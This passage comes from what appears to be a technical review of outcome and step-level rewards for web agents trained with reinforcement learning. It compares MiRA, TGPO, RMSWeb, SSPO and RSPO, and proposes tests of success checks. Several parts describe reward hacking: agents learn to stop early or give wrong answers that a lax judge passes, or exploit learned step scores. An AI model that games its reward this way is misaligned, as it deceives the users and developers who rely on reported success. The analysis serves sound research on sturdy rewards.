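The potential has to be zero at the end of a run because, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, no later move can subtract it. If the order's page kept its potential of 0.5 when the agent stopped there, run B would keep that 0.5 as reward, and shaping would again amount to the fixed bonus.

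The potential also must not depend on the action the agent is about to take. It may depend on the time, a result that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits to Devlin and Kudenko, and on the history of states, as *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves. Web agents need a potential that depends on the history, because the current page may not show whether the agent has already opened the order.

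Finally, γ in the formula must be the discount used in training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a loop can still earn a positive reward. With γ = 0.9, opening the order earns 0.45. Leaving the page one action later gives −0.5, which discounts to −0.45, so the loop earns nothing overall. If the designer leaves γ out of the formula but training still discounts by 0.9, opening earns 0.5 and leaving still discounts to −0.45, so each round trip earns 0.05.

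Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other added reward that depends on the move between states may change which strategy is best.

Shaping that keeps this guarantee leaves a run's total reward unchanged, so it doesn't help an algorithm that looks only at totals. A GRPO group of four failed runs still has four equal scores. It does help algorithms that score each action by its immediate reward plus an estimate of the next state's value. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the same point about totals for tasks that give reward only at the goal, and deliberately leaves the final potential in place to speed up learning. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a compromise, which is to shrink the extra reward during training until none is left.

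Shaping also preserves whatever the final reward favours, even when that reward is wrong. If the success check is an address rule, runs A and B both earn 1, and a penalty for each step ranks B above A. Even perfectly designed shaping leaves that ranking unchanged.

### MiRA

Google DeepMind's MiRA adds similar milestone rewards to reinforcement learning for web agents. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro split each request into a few subgoals. For "Tell me the status of my latest order and when will it arrive", the subgoals were to open the account page, go to the order history, identify the most recent order, and extract the status and arrival date.

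Wang and colleagues tested how well the subgoals tracked success. About 84% of the time, a successful run had completed a larger share of its subgoals than a failed run. But about 21% of the runs that completed every subgoal still failed, and about 40% of the successful runs had skipped at least one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also checks at each step which subgoals the agent has completed. Wang and colleagues turn these checks into a progress label between 0 and 1 that rises linearly between completed subgoals. They tie the last subgoal to the end of the run so the closing steps also earn credit. If run A completed its four subgoals after actions 1, 2, 3 and 5, its labels would be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1.

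A second model, the potential critic, learns to predict the label from the request, the actions so far and the current page. The agent's reward at each step is then

*r*′ = *r* + α[*P*(*s*′) − *P*(*s*)],

where *r* is the outcome reward, *P* is the predicted progress and α sets the weight of the milestones. Wang and colleagues used α = 0.3.

They trained Gemma3-12B in six phases. After each phase, they picked new practice tasks similar to the ones the agent had failed. The control was the same training without the potential critic. On WebArena-Lite, the results were:

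| Stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6.4% |
| After imitation | 30.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the outcome alone | about 35% |
| Reinforcement learning with milestone rewards | 43.0% |

The milestone rewards account for about eight percentage points, or 13 of the 165 tasks. Because the control used the same model, starting point and practice tasks, this is fairly good evidence that step credit helped. The ablation results are averages of three training runs.

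The gain depends on the weight α. In a separate sweep, success was 30.9% with α = 0, 31.5% with 0.1, 36.4% with 0.3, 28.5% with 0.5 and 25.5% with 0.8. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline above 0.3 to the agent pursuing subgoals at the expense of the task. They say the sweep used held-out validation tasks, but all five percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 165, the size of the test set. If they chose the weight on the test tasks, the 43.0% is slightly inflated.

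A potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential, so exact shaping would leave the best policy unchanged whatever weight it is given. MiRA's formula isn't exact, because it leaves out the discount factor γ, which is 0.9 in training, and because predicted progress doesn't return to zero when the run ends. Wang and colleagues prove in an appendix that the exact formula preserves the best policy. But they say in the main text that their method relaxes the conditions to make learning easier, so the proof doesn't cover the agent they trained.

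### More stops with the wrong answer

MiRA changed how the agent failed. Runs in which it got stuck, often repeating the same actions, fell from about 33% after imitation to about 21%, but runs in which it stopped with a message that WebArena's rules rejected rose to about 31%.

Wang and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that training rewards a successful stop heavily, so agents learn to stop even when they are unsure. The second is that the judge that labels the training runs, the reward model from WebRL, decides by whether the agent reached the right final page and often doesn't verify the answer. The final-page error therefore occurred in a real training run, although Wang and colleagues don't measure how much of the 31% it caused.

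The milestone labels offer little protection because Wang and colleagues restrict the shaping signal to runs marked successful, which all end with a progress of 1. The critic therefore has no examples of an agent that found the right page but ended badly, and it could easily predict the same progress for "Done" as for "$41.90". If the judge also passes run B, the agent gets the full outcome reward and most or all of the milestone credit.

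Wang and colleagues call the shift towards wrong stops preferable to getting stuck, because it shows that the agent can now navigate. That makes sense for a developer who plans to fix the answers next, though a wrong answer may be worse for the user than an obvious failure.

### Milestones checked in the site's database

A program can check milestones directly if the trainer controls the website. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had language models generate 500 websites in areas such as shopping, banking and healthcare, and then repaired them. The repairs raised the share of possible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. Before the repairs, the "Add to cart" button on one shopping site changed the page but put nothing in the cart, and no button set the status to "placed", which the success check required.

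Zhang, Cheng and colleagues break each task's success check into conditions φ<sub>*i*</sub>, each worth 1 if true and 0 if false, with weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. For "Buy a wireless mouse under $30", the conditions cover visiting the product, its price, the contents of the cart, the checkout form and the status of the order. Progress is the weighted share of true conditions:

Ψ(*s*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) ÷ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>.

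The reward for each action is

*r* = success + 0.5 × [Ψ(*s*′) − Ψ(*s*)] − 0.2 × rejected − 0.01.

"Success" is 1 if the task is now complete. "Rejected" is 1 if the action tried to make a change the site's rules don't allow. The last term is the penalty for each step. If the agent takes the mouse out of the cart, Ψ falls and the agent loses the credit, so it can't earn more by repeatedly adding and removing it.

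They trained a very small agent, with fewer than 10 million parameters, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO adapts. It completed 58.7% of tasks on generated sites it had not seen in training. Without the progress term it completed 42.6%. The benefit was smaller on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Unrepaired sites | Repaired sites, outcome reward only | Repaired sites, full reward |
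|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (180 compatible tasks) | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

On WebArena, the progress term added 3.9 points, or about seven tasks, but each score is uncertain by nearly three points either way. So the evidence that the term helps is weaker on realistic sites than on generated ones.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also checked whether high progress scores predicted success. They compared their reward with one based on visible changes to the page and with a language model's estimate of progress. Both alternatives often gave high scores to failed runs, because a page can look right while the database behind it is wrong. Their reward was better calibrated, and runs with a progress score of 0.7 succeeded about 70% of the time.

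This reward, like MiRA's, leaves γ out of the progress term and doesn't return progress to zero at the end. Suppose the order question had four equal conditions: opening the account, opening the history, opening the order, and answering correctly. Run B would keep 0.375 for progress and lose 0.04 for its four actions, for a total of 0.335. Run C would get 0.325, even though the agent tried to answer, because it took one more action. Run A would get 1.45, so the agent still has a strong reason to answer if it has a reasonable chance of being right.

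The designer would have to add the condition about the answer. The conditions Zhang, Cheng and colleagues list concern pages visited, form values, records created or changed, and whether the page matches the database. They don't include the text of the agent's reply. Without the condition about the answer, run B could meet every requirement.

### Merging runs into a tree

The alternative to defining milestones is to share out credit among actions after seeing which runs succeeded. Labelling every action by its run's result can mark the same click as good in one run and bad in another. In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found such conflicts in 38.71% of their raw data for Online-Mind2Web and 26.95% for a set of Chinese shopping tasks.

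Tree-Guided Preference Optimization merges identical states from different runs into one tree. Two states count as identical if their simplified addresses match and either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken the same actions since arriving at that address. Runs A, B and C would share a path to the latest order's page and split there, so the three clicks would no longer count as right in one run and wrong in the others.

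The system then scores each action in the tree with

*R* = *R*<sub>acc</sub> + *R*<sub>format</sub> + *R*<sub>red</sub> + α*R*<sub>subgoal</sub>.

The first part gives 1 if a vision model confirms that the action had the expected effect, and the second gives 1 if the action's format is valid. The third subtracts 1 if the agent returns to an earlier state. The last, weighted by α of 2 to 5, is the length of the shortest route to success divided by the length of the route through the current state. If the shortest route takes five actions, a state on that route scores 1 before weighting, and a state reached after two wasted actions scores 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71.

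At each branch, the system pairs a higher-scoring action with a lower-scoring one and trains the model to prefer the first, using a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). A pair's weight increases with its score difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores at that branch. When a branch has only two actions, the division cancels the difference, so every such pair gets the same weight.

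Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and tested it on Online-Mind2Web:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8% |
| Imitation | 31.8% |
| KTO with run-level labels | 27.1% |
| KTO with labels from the tree | 34.4% |
| DPO with labels from the tree | 34.0% |
| Full TGPO | 38.4% |

KTO learns from single examples marked good or bad. The two KTO rows are the cleanest test because they differ mainly in the labels. The tree's labels added 7.3 points. The further gain of TGPO over DPO is about 13 tasks out of 300, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues don't describe how they separated training tasks from test tasks, so the absolute scores may be too high.

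Merging states by appearance can also join states that differ in what the agent knows. Suppose an agent reads the amount on the order's page, returns to the shop's front page and answers "$41.90" there. The front page looks exactly as it did at the start, so the system merges the two states. Answering "$41.90" from the front page then counts as part of a successful path, so run D's guess gets the same credit.

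The tree depends heavily on the labels at the ends of its branches. If the success check is right, the shortest successful route to the order's total takes five actions and no route leads from "Done" to success, so the tree favours scrolling over stopping. If an address rule passes run B, the shortest route takes only four actions. Stopping with "Done" then scores 4 ÷ 4 = 1 on the last part of the formula, and scrolling scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 because it makes the route longer.

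With α between 2 and 5, "Done" then scores 0.4 to 1 point higher than scrolling. The vision model might cancel that lead by giving no credit for an action that leaves the page unchanged. Otherwise the system produces a preference for stopping without an answer, with no conflicting labels to reveal the mistake.

### Finding the step where two runs part

Microsoft's *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of runs to decide which steps are worth practising. It first collected runs with GPT-5.1 as the teacher. After each attempt, a model wrote a short guide to what had gone wrong, which the teacher received for its next attempt. Among tasks that the teacher failed the first time, 33.6% had two successful runs by the fifth round, compared with 20.9% without the guides. Agents based on Qwen3-VL then learned to imitate the successful runs.

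For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues pair a successful run with a failed run of the same task. A program searches backwards for the last point where the two agents were on similar pages but did different things. In one pair, both agents were trying to edit a job application and reached the same sign-in panel. One clicked to sign in, and the other scrolled away. The successful agent's page and action at that point become a training example, and the failed run isn't used again.

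This search produced about 4,550 examples. At each one, the agent proposes eight actions, and a program scores them against the successful agent's action:

| Match with the successful action | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 1.0 |
| Right in the essentials, such as the correct text box with slightly different text | 0.7 |
| Right type of action, wrong target | 0.3 |
| Wrong action | 0 |

GRPO compares the eight scores only if they differ enough and at least one reaches 0.55. Without the 0.55 minimum, GRPO would reinforce the least bad of eight wrong actions. When the scores don't meet both conditions, the system can train the agent directly on the correct action.

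Reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's success rate from 59.44% to 66.44% on Online-Mind2Web, by 3.7 points on WebVoyager and by 2.4 points on WebTailBench. When Liu and colleagues used all the training steps instead of the selected ones, the results were 2.0 to 5.7 points worse. GPT-4o judged success, using the agent's answer and the last four screenshots on two of the three benchmarks. Rosset and colleagues found that a similar judge passed many failed runs, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute scores.

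### What the failure types leave out

A language model assigned each selected example a type of failure:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the conclusion, or a source that breaks the task's requirements | 39.80% |
| Essential action or end point not completed | 18.73% |
| Blocked access or technical obstruction | 9.98% |
| Interface or navigation failure | 8.53% |
| Crash, timeout or evaluation failure | 7.38% |
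| Wrong item or broken requirement | 6.02% |
| Filter, sort or search not applied | 4.53% |
| Date, time or availability not verified | 2.26% |
| Target not found | 1.82% |
| Error in extracting or calculating an answer, or a missing field | 0.64% |
| Login, payment or privacy error | 0.31% |

The table describes only the examples that survived selection, so it doesn't show that agents rarely misread a page or leave out part of an answer. Liu and colleagues balanced the categories, limited any one area of activity to 30% of the examples, and capped technical obstructions at 10%. More importantly, the program searches only the steps before the last one.

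That rule excludes the failures in runs B and C. Run C matches run A until the final answer, and run B differs from run A only when it stops, which is also a final step. The program finds no earlier difference in either pair, so neither would produce a training example. We can therefore learn little from the 0.64% about how often agents fail to deliver an answer.

The same rule limits the harm from a wrong success label. If the check wrongly passes run B and the program pairs it with a run that opened the wrong order, the training example is the click on the right order, which is still correct. If final steps were eligible, the scoring would be risky, because a final action that correctly signals success but has different text scores 0.7.

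The imitation stage has no such protection. It uses every step of the runs marked successful, and Liu and colleagues keep runs of 3 to 30 steps, so run B, with four actions, would be included. The teacher also stops attempting a task after two successes, including false ones. If it produces run B twice, the agent's only demonstrations for that task are false successes that end in "Done".

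## Choosing between outcome and step-level rewards

Most of the methods described so far beat the baseline their developers chose, but they usually differed from it in more than the reward. A fair test changes only the reward and keeps the model, tasks, algorithm and budget the same. Few experiments on agents come close to this, and most of those that do use search tools or a simulated shop instead of a real browser.

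### Two results from mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues measured wrong final answers and mistakes in the reasoning, which they call trace error. Feedback on the final answer alone made wrong answers rare and needed fewer labels than feedback on the steps. Keeping trace error low required feedback on the steps or something that approximated it.

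As a general rule, they recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. They give question answering as a case where the reasoning matters, because a user can hardly rely on an answer without seeing its sources. Run D is a similar case on the web, because the agent gives the right amount without opening the order.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step labels, but in training verifiers, which are models that rate solutions written by another model. One kind of verifier learned from automatic checks of the final answer, and the other from people's labels on every step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from step labels at about 8%. The large training sets were not directly comparable, so Lightman and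 colleagues added smaller experiments in which a large model supplied the labels.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Uesato and colleagues tested which feedback trains a model to produce right answers, while Lightman and colleagues tested which labels train a better reward model. A reward model trained on final answers learns to give high scores to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which matters a great deal when it is used to pick one solution out of many.

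In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same split in later work. Process reward models are often better at choosing among answers, but their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better. Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter have only guided an agent's choices during a task, so they were tested where step scores tend to do well.

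### Agents that search for answers

Retrieval agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents. They face the same problem as a web agent on an information task, but without clicks, forms or page layouts.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, trained a 7B agent of this kind. They scored a partial run by completing it several times and averaging the correctness of the answers, with a discount for long runs. Average exact-match accuracy on five question sets was:

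| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Outcome reward, 5,000 questions | 21.3% |
| Outcome reward, 10,000 questions | 32.0% |
| Step-level reward, 5,000 questions | 34.5% |

The step-level reward leads by 13 points with the same number of questions and by 2.5 points with half as many. But the step-level agent learned from preference pairs that came from GPT-4o's searches, while the outcome agent learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Some of the lead may therefore come from copying a stronger model.

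Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, ran the best-controlled comparison. They put four methods into the same GRPO code and trained each on the same 9,000 questions. Search-R1 uses only the final answer. GiGPO compares actions that different runs took from similar states, Tree-GRPO branches a run and compares the branches, and IGPO rewards each search for making the right answer more probable to the model. Average accuracy was:

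| Model and tool-call format | Search-R1 (outcome only) | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO | IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 47.2% | 44.6% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 44.6% | 41.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.4% | 45.4% | 44.9% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.6% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model, XML | 45.5% | 43.5% | 40.5% | 29.7% |

The outcome reward scored highest in three of the five settings, but only by 0.4 to 2.0 points. Averaged over all five, it ties with GiGPO at 44.4%. The clearest result is that IGPO does poorly with the less capable models, whose own probabilities are an unreliable measure of whether a search helped.

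Step credit also changed how the agents searched. GiGPO raised the share of relevant documents its agent found from 40.0% to 49.6%, but the agent's searches overlapped more. Tree-GRPO raised overlap from 8.7% to 26.5%, and the share of relevant documents found fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues describe this as over-correction, where credit for one aspect of searching harms another.

Their other finding is directly relevant to run D. The standard document collection lacked the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The outcome-trained agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory. In 866 groups, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so GRPO rewarded guessing. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training algorithms.

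These tasks were short, with at most four tool calls and usually about two searches, so there were few steps to assign credit to. The results are weak evidence about a 50-step browser task.

### Step signals that only set the size of the update

Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, studied longer runs on the open web, averaging about 20 turns. Their agent searches and reads pages but doesn't fill in forms. Their method, SSPO, uses the outcome reward to decide whether to encourage or discourage a run, and a second signal to decide how strongly to update each step.

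The signal comes from a copy of the agent that has a few pieces of evidence for the correct answer and is told which wrong answer the run gave. If *P*<sub>T</sub> is the probability that this informed copy gives to a step and *P*<sub>S</sub> is the agent's own probability, a step in a penalised run has its penalty multiplied by

*w* = min(*P*<sub>S</sub> ÷ *P*<sub>T</sub>, 1 + ε).

If the copy assigns a step twice the probability that the agent did, the penalty halves. If it assigns a lower probability, the penalty grows, up to a limit set by ε. Runs with a correct answer keep their normal update.

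In run B, this method could reduce the penalty on the three correct clicks and increase it on "Done". When Wu and colleagues rescored 512 failed runs, the method increased the penalty on the last step in 86.3% of them. It doesn't help if the success check passes run B, because it then treats the run as correct and leaves every step's reward unchanged.

| Training of the 8B agent | BrowseComp | GAIA | FRAMES | Average |
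|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 11.7% | 44.8% | 67.2% | 41.2% |
| Then GRPO | 13.6% | 47.3% | 69.8% | 43.6% |
| Then SSPO | 15.7% | 49.3% | 73.0% | 46.0% |

SSPO after 100 steps also beat GRPO after 200, with only about 5% more overhead per training step. However, SSPO needed another model to collect evidence for about 6,000 questions. Without that evidence, it did no better than GRPO on a subset of BrowseComp (12.4% against 12.8%).

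Training the agent to imitate the informed copy directly did worse than GRPO, at 11.8%. The copy needed 3.5 turns per question while the agent needed 17.7, so imitation taught the agent to stop searching early.

### Agents that shop

WebShop is a simulated text-only shop in which the agent searches for, selects and buys a product. The reward depends on how well the product matches the request. The task is closer to a booking than to the order question, since the purchase itself is the result.

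Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, learn step rewards during training. After each batch, they train a second model to prefer the successful runs to the failed ones. An action's reward is

*r* = β log(*P*<sub>new</sub> ÷ *P*<sub>old</sub>),

where *P*<sub>new</sub> is its probability under that second model and *P*<sub>old</sub> its probability under the agent. They convert step and outcome rewards into separate advantages and add the two.

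The step rewards come entirely from outcome labels, so a faulty check's mistakes would carry over to them. With WebShop's reliable check, they raised a 7B model's success rate from 77.4% to 86.5%. In a single-seed ablation, the success rate was 76.6% with the outcome reward alone, 81.3% when the two rewards were added before computing advantages, and 89.1% when their advantages were computed separately and then added. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that steps should get credit only if the run succeeds. Their formula doesn't strictly enforce this, because a large step advantage can outweigh the penalty on a failed run.

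Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, address the opposite concern, that dense rewards are biased. When they trained an agent on WebShop using only a learned step reward, success rose and then fell while the step reward kept rising.

Their remedy is to use the dense reward only to find new runs:

1. Train a copy of the agent on the dense reward for three steps.
2. Let the copy attempt tasks, and replace the dense rewards on its runs with outcome rewards.
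3. Train the original agent for three steps on outcome rewards, taking one-eighth of its data from the copy's best runs.
4. Repeat from the updated agent.

| WebShop success | Outcome reward only | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, GRPO | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| 1.5B model, PPO | 57.3% | 69.3% |
| 7B model, GRPO | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| 7B model, PPO | 70.6% | 74.0% |

The averages are over three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 6.6 points, so some of the smaller gains may be noise. RSPO also needs extra computation to train the copy. In the most useful control, the copy was trained on outcome rewards instead, and the 1.5B model with GRPO succeeded on 64.1% of tasks, compared with 70.6% when the copy was trained on the dense reward. The dense reward therefore seems to have helped the copy find useful runs that training on outcome rewards missed.

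The form of the step credit also matters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, split a request into conditions that depend on one another. If the agent picks the wrong type of product, it loses some of the credit for choosing the size but keeps the credit for meeting the price limit. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, their method beat GiGPO by up to 10 points with the same training budget and software. GiGPO also gives credit to individual actions, so this result compares two forms of step credit, not step credit with an outcome reward.

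Scores from different papers are a poor guide to choosing between the two kinds of reward. GRPO with the same 7B model on WebShop reached 80.1% in Liu, Wang and colleagues' experiments and 68.5% in Liu, Guo and colleagues'. That 11.6-point difference is larger than the 7B model's gain from step-level credit in either paper, which was 9.1 points in the first and at most 6.5 in the second, averaged over three seeds.

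### Finishing more tasks than the agent solves

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) covers information tasks with several parts, such as listing every member of a conference committee. The researchers trained an 8B agent with GRPO and the reward

*R* = *R*<sub>correct</sub> + 0.3 *R*<sub>format</sub> + 0.5 *R*<sub>process</sub>,

where the first term gives partial credit for a partly correct answer, the second rewards a valid format and the third rewards productive use of the tools.

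On 150 test tasks, the share with a finished answer rose from 50.7% to 96.0%, but the share with a fully correct answer rose only from 22.0% to 33.3%. The number of finished but wrong answers rose from 43 to 94.

The reward gives the agent an incentive to stop early. On one question, the agent gave a wrong answer after six rounds and received 0.8, more than it would have for not answering. On another, it found two of the seven items in a list and received 1.58 out of a possible 1.8, because the fuzzy comparison scored the answer 0.78 for correctness. Among the tasks the agent failed to solve fully, the share with an early, incomplete answer rose from 14% before training to 39% after.

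The researchers used the same reward in all three training runs and varied only the data, so they can't say how much of the gap the reward caused. They suggest capping the weights for format and process at 0.1 and giving process credit only when correctness is above zero. They warn that few samples may then earn process credit, since an exact-match reward was above zero on only 6.5% of 1,456 training samples.

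### The argument for outcome rewards

Supporters of outcome rewards argue that one success check takes less work to build and audit than a score for every action. The RSPO experiment with the dense reward alone illustrates what they fear. They can also point to Yang and colleagues, whose 4B browser agent outperformed its much larger teacher after training with little more than a verdict on each run.

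GRPO also implicitly assigns credit to individual steps. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved that when runs share an identical opening, GRPO in effect gives that opening the average reward of all the runs that begin with it. Runs A, B and C share their first three clicks, and one of the three runs succeeds, so those clicks have an average reward of 1/3. After subtracting the group's mean of 1/4 and dividing by its standard deviation, the clicks' advantage is +0.19 in each run. This adds up to +0.58, the same as the sum of the advantages calculated from each run's own reward.

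The proof assumes one update per batch and openings that match word for word. Web agents often write out their reasoning before each click, so two runs can make the same click without sharing an opening. Credit can still average out in that case, but the proof doesn't cover it.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors that grow polynomially with the length of the task, so the difference could still be large at 50 steps. The proof also assumes that the data covers good behaviour, which it does not when the agent never succeeds.

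### The argument for step-level rewards

The argument for step-level rewards is that long tasks rarely produce a success to learn from, and that an outcome label reinforces every step of a lucky or wrongly accepted run. The best evidence from browser tasks is Google DeepMind's MiRA experiment, where milestone rewards raised the WebArena-Lite score by about eight points.

Other kinds of agent show a similar pattern. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a coding agent trained with outcome rewards improved for 15 steps but fell back to about its starting level by step 20, while one with verified step rewards improved throughout. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained only on outcomes, unlike one with step rewards, settled into a narrow range of behaviour after 200 steps and stopped improving.

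The form of the progress reward matters too. *ViStep-RL* (2026) compares rewarding each change in progress with rewarding the current level of progress at every step, which rewards the same achievement repeatedly. With the same model and budget, the visual agent solved 25.8% of tasks when rewarded for changes and 22.6% when rewarded for the current level. It solved 23.8% without any progress reward, so rewarding the current level was worse than not rewarding progress.

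The strongest argument for step-level rewards is that they speed up learning on long tasks. They can correct bad outcome labels only if they contain independent information, such as the state of the site's database or a person's demonstration.

### A procedure for choosing

Before comparing outcome and step-level rewards, a developer should confirm that the success check can read the output the task requires. If the user wants an amount, the check has to read the agent's answer. If the user wants a booking, it has to read the booking record. A check that can't do this should be repaired first, because most forms of step credit will add to its error.

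**How often does the starting agent succeed?** GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* on each of eight independent attempts, the share of mixed groups is 1 − *p*<sup>8</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>:

| Success per attempt | Mixed groups |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |

Outcome rewards are a sensible default when the agent's success rate is 10% or more. Below about 5%, starting with demonstrations, easier tasks or successful runs from a stronger model is usually better, with step credit added if those aren't enough. These thresholds are judgments, not measured limits. The developer should also measure success on each task, since an average of 10% may mean the agent always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest.

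**Are any actions irreversible?** In training, this is mostly not a problem if the developer can reset the site. On a live site, the agent needs approval before a payment or deletion, whichever reward it trained on, because a low score afterward doesn't undo the action.

If a program can read milestones from the site's state, the developer can reward changes in progress, giving that reward a small weight and resetting progress to zero at the end of the run. Otherwise, the developer can use a model to score each action, though an agent may learn to exploit those scores.

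Yang and colleagues paid about 1.3 cents for each verdict on a whole run. At that price, judging ten actions from each run, 432,000 in total, would cost about $5,450. The small Web-Shepherd model would judge them for about $2,000, by its developers' estimate. Checking a result with a database query costs almost nothing.

### An information task

For the task "How much did I pay for my most recent order?", the check should compare the reported amount with 41.90 and require the agent to visit the order's page before answering. The task takes about five actions and changes nothing on the site. An agent that gets each action right 90% of the time succeeds in 59% of runs, so an outcome reward is enough.

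Suppose the developer still wants to reward the three clicks that lead to the order. Let *S* be 1 if the check passes and 0 otherwise, and let *P* be the share of those clicks completed. An ungated reward is *S* + 0.5*P*. A gated reward is *S*(1 + 0.5*P*), which gives credit for the clicks only if the check passes.

| Run | Ungated reward | Ungated advantage | Gated reward | Gated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
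| A | 1.5 | +1.61 | 1.5 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.15 | 0 | −0.58 |

Gating stops run B from getting step credit, but it also removes everything step credit added, leaving the same advantages as the outcome reward alone. If all four runs fail, each gets 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group, even if it found the order in one run and got lost in the others. A weak agent needs step credit most in these cases.

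The gated bonus affects training only when a group contains several successes, and it can do harm in those groups. Suppose four runs all succeed, but in one of them the agent finds the order through the search box and completes only two of the three listed clicks. That run gets a reward of 1.33, and the others get 1.5. After GRPO divides by the small standard deviation, the run has an advantage of −1.73, although the user got the right amount. Successful runs often skip a subgoal, as the MiRA experiments showed.

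SSPO and RSPO are better options than the gate for a developer who wants to learn from failed runs. SSPO's weights reduce the penalty on good steps while still counting the run as a failure. RSPO uses the dense reward only to find runs, which the outcome check then scores. Neither method has been tried on a browser task.

If a list question gives partial credit for correctness, a gate that opens at any score above zero will open when the agent finds only two of seven items. The developer should either require the whole list or penalize missing items enough to make another search worthwhile.

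### A booking task

If a user asks for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday, a booking for the wrong day may produce much the same confirmation page, so the check should read the booking record. It should find exactly one new booking, with the right passenger, date and flight, and no other changes. If the user also asked for the confirmation number, the check must read the agent's reply as well.

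A booking like this could take 20 actions. At that length, an agent with 90% reliability per action fails every attempt in about a third of groups of eight. It is reasonable to start with demonstrations and an outcome reward on a resettable copy of the site. If most groups still fail after that, the booking system offers useful milestones:

- results for the right route and date are open
- the cheapest direct flight is selected
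- the passenger's details are attached to that flight
- the booking exists

Each condition names the right flight or date. A looser condition such as "a flight is selected" would also reward progress towards a ticket for the wrong day, Saturday.

Potential-based shaping suits algorithms that score each action, such as PPO. It has no effect on GRPO when GRPO compares whole-run totals. In that case, the developer has to either leave some reward for progress in the total, which slightly rewards unfinished bookings, or use a version of GRPO that compares individual steps.

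Gating loses more information here than on the order question. An agent that finds the right flight but mistypes the passenger's name has done most of the work, yet gating gives it the same 0 as an agent that never opened the search page. So on a resettable site with a reliable database check, an ungated progress reward with a small weight is the better choice early in training. The developer can reduce the weight to zero once the agent completes bookings regularly.

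## Testing a reward before and during training

Before training, a developer can find many faults in a success check by running it on attempts already known to have succeeded or failed. But the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a check that worked at the start also needs testing during training.

### Scripted agents that should fail

The simplest test replaces the agent with short scripts that don't do the task. For the order question, four scripts cover the commonest faults:

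| Script | What it does | Likely fault if the check passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Gives no answer and changes nothing | The starting state already satisfies the check |
| Reaches the page and stops (run B) | Opens the latest order, replies "Done" | The check ignores the answer |
| Answers without browsing (run D) | Replies "$41.90" from the starting page | The check doesn't require evidence |
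| Lists every candidate | Opens the latest order, replies with all the totals in the account | The check searches for a substring |

The developer has to decide beforehand whether run D is a failure. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive only if the designer wants the steps to be valid.

Another script should do the task properly, because a check that rejects everything would pass all four tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend such an automatic solver in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which includes a checklist for benchmark builders. The checklist also covers whether an agent can pass by guessing or by naming every possible answer, and whether substring matching handles negation, since "not $41.90" contains "$41.90". They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found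 faults in how seven of them judge success. On one, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

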